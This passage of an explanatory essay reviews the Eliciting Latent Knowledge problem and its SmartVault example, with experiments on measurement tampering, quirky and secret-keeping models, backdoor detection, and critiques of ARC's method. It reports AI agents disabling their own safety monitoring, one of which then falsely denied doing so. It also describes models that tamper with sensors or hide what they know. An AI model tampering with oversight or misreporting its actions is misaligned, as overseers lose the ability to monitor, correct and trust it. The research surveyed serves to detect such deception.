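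The forecast was loose enough that this could count as a success. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now had a clearer list of what it needed and had ruled out many easier approaches. But it was spending about a third of its research time on defining "explanation", and thought there was a good chance that no plan, including its own, could find the explanations. ARC's current work on estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically also relies on the model's internals, but it no longer depends on the SmartVault question of whether the diamond is still there.

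### Building a vault whose contents researchers can check

In the SmartVault example, nobody can check whether the diamond is still there after a perfect robbery, but an experiment needs a fact that the researchers know and withhold from the method they are testing.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault in short Python programs. The vault is a list that starts with a "Diamond" object in it. A protector and a robber each run some code, and three print statements then report the vault's shine, hardness and contents. These printouts correspond to the camera, and what the list actually contains is the hidden truth. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shine and contents, so all three printouts indicate a diamond that isn't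 there.

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the printouts. They then tried to turn it into a detector of whether the diamond was really there, using 5,000 trusted programs without successful tampering and 20,000 others for which the method had access to the printouts but not the correct answers. In about 2,000 of those 20,000, every printout was positive but the diamond was gone. Three other datasets had the same structure.

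| Dataset | Hidden truth | Measurements | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in the story earn its target profit? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | Three techniques beat simple baselines |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features of a rewritten text | Two techniques beat simple baselines |
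| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Test cases | Simple baselines did better than the new techniques |

For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained detectors on the hidden truth, and none of the techniques performed as well as these detectors. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gap on the diamond dataset, describing it as small in one place and large in another.

One of the more successful techniques was to look for signs of failed tampering. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the footage conflicts, and a detector trained on such conflicts may also recognize tampering that fools both. It's reasonable to expect this to work in ordinary cases, but ARC's contest rules allowed the breaker to assume undetectable tampering that shares no recognizable features with the detectable kind. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the technique works in the worst case.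 The researchers also generated the benchmark's tampering from 76 handwritten templates, whereas the SmartVault's AI finds ways to tamper by search. Roger and colleagues call the diamond dataset their least realistic, although it was the easiest to work with.

### Models that know the answer and give another

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the gap between what a model has learned and what it outputs, but did not use the vault. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" did. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 25 + 31 = 66 true. They did this with eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

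In this experiment, the correct answer corresponds to the diamond, and Bob's output corresponds to the misleading camera. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that had learned Bob's errors averaged 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, scoring about 0.79. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

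So a model can keep a readable trace of the right answer while it gives the wrong one. That is encouraging for the direct translator, but the questions were about things like sums and capital cities, which people already have concepts for, so we can't infer from the experiment what would happen with an ontology mismatch.

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, and could tell Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Part of that success probably came from the names, since every trusted example contained "Alice" and a detector could do well by flagging prompts without it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen in training. For the detector they compared directly, the extra names made the task harder or no easier on every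 dataset except modular addition. Some detectors still did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

ARC's follow-up had also recommended testing methods on backdoor detection. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, so researchers who plant one know which of two mechanisms produced each output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that checks how well trusted examples can explain an output. On image models, it averaged a defense rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The planted trigger takes the place of the tampered camera, so the experiment tests whether a method can tell two mechanisms apart, but not whether it could do so if nobody had planted either one.

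Other recent experiments train a model to hide a fact, then try to extract it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to give clues to a secret word without stating it, and recovered the word both with and without looking at the model's internals. A later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is female, while denying that they knew it. The most effective techniques involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue. In SmartVault terms, the secret corresponds to the diamond and the denial to the false camera image. These experiments test whether people can get past a model's denial of something they would easily understand. The human simulator is a different problem because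 it answers as a person would and may have no secret to reveal. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which builds on the ELK report and the quirky models, instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

### A proof about the two reporters

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vault with an AI weather reporter. The reporter receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, which correspond to the camera footage. People want to know whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. The developers can reward answers based only on what they can observe, so the reward can't depend directly on the sunshine.

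By their definition, an answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the value that the evaluator considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some later situation. A capable honest AI and the simulator can then earn the same reward in training, and a method that doesn't distinguish between equally successful AIs may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the maximum reward is a simulator. These theorems formalize the SmartVault's two difficulties, that honest AIs and human simulators can tie when the labels are perfect and that bad labels favor the human simulator.

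The paper's title is broader than its theorem, which covers only training that depends solely on an AI's behavior. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine how the AI computes its answers, and the builder had already turned to such methods after better labels failed.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes ontology mismatches, which were the starting point for every counterexample in ARC's contest rules. Friedl and colleagues leave that case to future work, and note that it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model of the world.

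## What do critics say the example and the game distort?

Some readers took the robber in the SmartVault story for the adversary. One described this confusion in a comment on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, after discussing ELK with a group. To this reader, the robber seemed to be an outsider trying to get past the vault, while the danger that mattered in practice was an AI fooling a human. Whether the robber put up a screen also seemed to depend entirely on what the AI did, so the reader wondered whether the two were working together.

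The reader suggested replacing the vault with a "SmartFabricator", a machine that arranges carbon atoms into diamonds. It could make a fake diamond or a screen to put in front of the camera, and the example would not have to explain a robber. Someone replied that this was basically the same problem, and that the vault could also put up a screen to hide a theft it had allowed. Another reader preferred the robber because he allows a second kind of failure. If he beats the vault's defenses unnoticed, the AI doesn't have to hide anything and only has to answer that the diamond is safe.

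Another reader asked how ELK differs from a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly changes the messages between two people. The answer was that such an attack has three parties and ELK has two, a human and an AI that may be lying.

### Better locks and better sensors

If the robber is the adversary, better security is the obvious remedy, and several readers proposed it. One suggested attaching a chip to the diamond that constantly sends a timestamped, cryptographically signed signal. Someone replied that a thief could slice off the part with the chip and steal the rest. The first reader then added chips on every side, along with checks that nothing had come within 10 centimeters of the diamond and that the weight on the pedestal was right. Another reader suggested a lidar, which measures depth, and a lamp to test whether the stone refracts light as the real one does. A third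 would give the AI its rewards only when someone checked the vault, at a time the AI couldn't know. A fourth designed a plexiglass case 25 centimeters thick, with sleeping gas inside.

These measures might stop a burglar, but in ELK the AI runs the building and searches for plans whose results look right, so each new sensor adds one more reading that a plan must make look right. A reader from outside ARC argued that assuming nobody can tamper with the chip assumes the conclusion, because the AI may understand physics that we don't. A surprise visit fails if the visitor can't tell a good fake from the diamond.

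The contest rules allow for a worse case, in which the AI has disconnected the camera and the actuators from the world and replaced them with a simulation that convinces people, so that nothing they do afterwards reveals a problem. Human inspectors are vulnerable too, as the report's example of the incapacitated guard shows.

One early prizewinner made a more careful case for sensors, proposing that an AI write step-by-step instructions for building new ones and that people test the designs in many scenarios. A second AI would then look for the places where sensor readings would be most likely to make people reject a plan. The prizewinner argued that the possible kinds of sensor are finite and asked for a specific harm that no small combination of them could detect. Another reader thought this would work only for facts that some sensor could verify. An AI trained to report whether the diamond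 is "safe" might instead learn to report whether it is "shmafe", meaning safe from every attack that people can understand or detect, and no training example could separate the two.

Other readers treated the vault as a real building. One asked why anyone would make a vault too complicated for a person to run, when about ten controls are enough to drive a car. The same reader pointed out that the owner may want the diamond back, that somebody has to dust it, and that a thief could carry off the whole vault. The argument needs only an AI that finds useful plans people can't follow, but a newcomer can't easily tell which details of a vivid story matter. We can't tell from the thread how common such confusions were, because ARC had asked for basic questions.

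ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes real tampering by AI agents, whether or not the SmartVault is contrived. Two agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during routine coding work, and one of them then falsely denied it. People discovered and easily understood what these agents had done, whereas the SmartVault illustrates tampering that leaves no evidence for people to find.

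### Is the question about the diamond always clear?

In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, Charlie Steiner doubted that the diamond could keep disputes about meaning out of the problem, as it was meant to. He argued that if it matters how people define "the same diamond", it is a mistake to assume that the sameness is a property of the diamond itself. He had no objection to a method limited to judgments that people are basically competent to make, but he worried about one that assumes they are competent to make every judgment of interest until something goes wrong, especially if an optimizer is pushing towards cases where the details of human concepts matter.

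Mark Xu wrote that there is no ambiguity about whether the room contains a diamond, though there may be ambiguity about whether a person could detect it from any set of observations. Ramana Kumar thought these were the same ambiguity, depending on what counts as an observation. If tiny robots were filtering everything a person sees, for example, the person could still find out whether the diamond is there, provided that "any set of observations" includes what they would see after disabling the robots.

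Christiano answered that ARC had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but that clear cases were easy to construct. For example, we can imagine a toy universe where we know exactly which features of the world give rise to people's beliefs about diamonds, and can check whether those features are present even if nothing the people inside could do would let them find out. He said he would want more precise concepts if all the counterexamples were borderline, but that existing strategies fail in clear cases. He allowed that precise definitions might still help find a solution, or that the current counterexamples might have problems ARC hadn't noticed.

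This answer works well for the breaker, who needs only one clear failure, but it is less help to a builder whose strategy seems to work. The search would then cover enormous numbers of plans to find ones that get a "yes" from the reporter, and some of those plans could be the borderline cases Steiner had in mind.

Another objection, from a reader in the contest comments, is to the condition that a model counts as understanding a question if it can predict people's answers to hypothetical ones. The reader imagined asking someone, "The camera is hacked and the diamond is in the robber's pocket; is it really in the room?" A model could predict the answer "no" just by assuming that the person believes the premise, without connecting "in the room" to where the diamond actually is. The reader concluded that meeting the condition shows only that the model knows how people talk. If so, a breaker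 who relies on the condition hasn't ruled out an innocent misunderstanding.

### What the report left out

One of the three later reviewers, a contest entrant who credited ELK with helping newcomers, thought it read like a paper without an introduction or discussion section. The reviewer had heard people ask whether ELK was the whole alignment problem and what would remain after solving it. Some asked how anyone could obtain such a powerful predictor before it overpowered humanity. Others asked whether the reporter would also have to be superintelligent, and therefore need aligning too.

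These questions are easy to miss in the vault example because it starts with a predictor that already works and stays where its owner put it. Christiano answered some of them in later comments, but the reviewer still wanted a clearer account of how ELK fits into a wider plan.

The reviewer also said that the report's length and density were among the most common complaints about it, and suggested a glossary, more real-world examples and better captions. These changes would have taken time, and the reviewer didn't think it unreasonable for ARC to decide against them. But the contest had brought in many people who were new to the field and had few other concrete problems to work on, so the report shaped how they saw alignment as a whole, a broader subject than ARC had set out to explain.

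### Does the game reject too much?

In ARC's game, a strategy loses if it fails in even one possible world, however strange. When an entrant asked whether an exponentially unlikely counterexample would count, the reply was that a strategy may flip coins and fail with a small probability, but that probability must be small in every possible world, so a builder can't rely on the bad worlds being rare.

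This rule also affects arguments about what training would produce. The same entrant had proposed starting with an evaluator who is easy to fool, punishing the reporter severely for deception, and then moving on to slightly stronger evaluators, so that the reporter might learn never to deceive anyone. The breaker answered that the reporter might learn to imitate the strongest evaluator in the series, number 100. The entrant then changed the design so that the reporter would never see that evaluator's labels.

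A respondent said this wasn't enough and described a way to think about the worst case. If you drew reporters at random from a giant barrel and kept the first one that did perfectly in training, you might get one that imitates evaluator 100. Gradient descent doesn't work like that, but the builder had to show that it would definitely not find such a reporter. "It's your game, you get to make the rules," the entrant replied.

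Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to settling questions about training this way. He wrote, in response to Abram Demski's later essay on the method, that it encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

Turner's own example also involved a diamond. A network that has learned to predict and imitate ordinary data is rewarded for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. A breaker will point out that the network might learn to seek the reward itself and manipulate whoever gives it. Turner conjectured that the network wouldn't start out with a detailed model of its own training. If the first updates strengthened its concept of a diamond, the network would already be earning the reward by acting on that concept, so later updates would do little to build a rival goal.

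He granted that this might be wrong, but he thought researchers should investigate which training conditions make it true, for example by locating the concepts behind the network's decisions and watching how rewards change them. He often saw people conclude from a breaker's argument that basic reinforcement learning couldn't work, and then devise complicated schemes to avoid using it.

Demski replied that the game is a way of searching through possible plans. A counterexample makes one plan look less promising, but researchers can return to it if they get stuck elsewhere. The builder may give arguments like Turner's, or defend a conclusion as probable instead of certain. If a counterexample depends on something an experiment could settle, the builder can run the experiment next. Demski suggested that any bias towards treating counterexamples as decisive came from how people, possibly including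 himself, played the game.

Turner conceded much of this. He wrote that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not an idealized version of it. He agreed that the neglect of experiments had been most of his point.

They still disagreed about how much experiments could settle. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because he didn't see how to generalize confidently from today's networks to much more capable ones. He compared it to working out what lies beyond the next hill by examining only this side. He also expected a large enough network to contain the beginnings of both the wanted goal and the unwanted one before training favored either. Turner doubted this but wasn't sure. He noted that the same reasoning would imply that every possible training objective is unsafe, and thought it singled out one bad outcome among the many things a network might learn.

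Demski's defense describes a more permissive game than the one in the ELK report. In the report's game, the builder can win by showing that a scenario is implausible, but not by showing that it is merely improbable. A strategy's defeat in that game is therefore little evidence of whether it is worth trying on a real system.

ARC has accepted a version of this limit. A reader of an early draft asked how likely each of the builder's penalties was to help in practice, and suspected that penalizing complexity or computing time could make matters worse if the predictor's concepts were very unlike ours. ARC found this plausible for complexity and somewhat less so for computing time, but replied that its method wasn't well suited to answering most such questions. Once it gave up on the worst case, it would prefer messier reasoning and concentrate on designing experiments. The theoretical work would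 contribute possible algorithms and difficulties to look out for.

ARC also explained why it might combine several penalties that had each failed in the game. If reporters take little compute to train compared with the predictor, people could train many of them by different methods and be suspicious whenever any one reported tampering. The methods could fail for different reasons, so if one reporter missed the tampering, another might still report it.

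### Is ELK the wrong part of the problem?

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, makes the broadest criticism in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly start to generalize far beyond its training and its alignment doesn't keep up. He thinks most alignment plans, including ELK, assume this problem won't arise.

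He first argues that an AI might gain new abilities by some route other than gradient descent, much as humanity's technological knowledge accumulated in culture rather than in genes. Developers who used a reporter to find bad behavior might then be unable to correct it quickly with further training.

The AI might also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. Soares imagines someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. The scans eventually reveal what the visual cortex is representing, but then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and the same tools are of little use for interpreting its thoughts about topology. A reporter that could interpret the AI's new concepts would need to be very capable itself, and its developers would have to keep it honest through the same abrupt change in capabilities.

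Soares also thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably keep making diamonds after such a turn. He considers truthfulness a harder target because a diamond is carbon atoms in a lattice, while what counts as telling the truth depends on what the AI's operators have in mind and on which translations of its concepts into theirs would be manipulative. If he is right, the SmartVault's plain question of whether the diamond is still there makes an honest reporter look simpler than it is.

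Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the plans he discussed, and mentioned that Christiano had been on vacation the last time Soares tried to understand ELK.

Christiano replied that researchers can work productively by finding the hardest concrete difficulties they can understand and trying to make progress on them. Researchers won't foresee every problem this way, but they can learn general lessons from the ones they solve. He thought Soares was relying on an intuition about the "hard part" that was too vague to guide research.

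He then listed ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary gradient descent. It might search for good ideas internally, or some of its patterns of thought might spread at the expense of others. It might also reason about how to think better, or adopt new algorithms. Christiano saw real problems here but no reason to abandon the approach. An internal search, for instance, raises much the same difficulties as gradient descent. An AI that had been aligned until then would also want to stay aligned when it chose new ways of thinking, though it might fail.

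Christiano took the objection that the AI's concepts could outrun the reporter to mean either that ELK might be unsolvable or that gradient descent might not be the source of the new concepts. He pictured the reporter changing along with the model, so that the task is to find a good reporter after one step of gradient descent, given a good one before it. He asked what computation an AI might be doing that would make this fail.

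John Wentworth objected that making a problem concrete may itself be the hard part, in which case people who work only on concrete problems will miss it. Christiano answered that he wanted examples of the difficulty and of how particular approaches fail because of it, and that a problem can be "concrete" in this sense without being formalized. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer not to bother with man-in-the-middle attacks because the real difficulty is that security is hard.

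He conceded that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail for a reason nobody can turn into a concrete story. Soares's post doesn't provide a worked case of a reporter failing at the sharp left turn, so a breaker has little to use. The lack of a worked case doesn't make the sharp left turn less likely, but a research program built on stories like the SmartVault will tend to postpone work on dangers that are hard to tell as stories.

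### Everyone working on one problem

When many people learn alignment from the same example, they may also make the same mistakes. The reviewer who had wanted more context sympathized with the argument that ELK had reduced independent thinking. Contest proposals converged, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. The reviewer also recalled that newcomers had few concrete problems to choose from at the time. Without ELK, some of them might have had nothing definite to work on.
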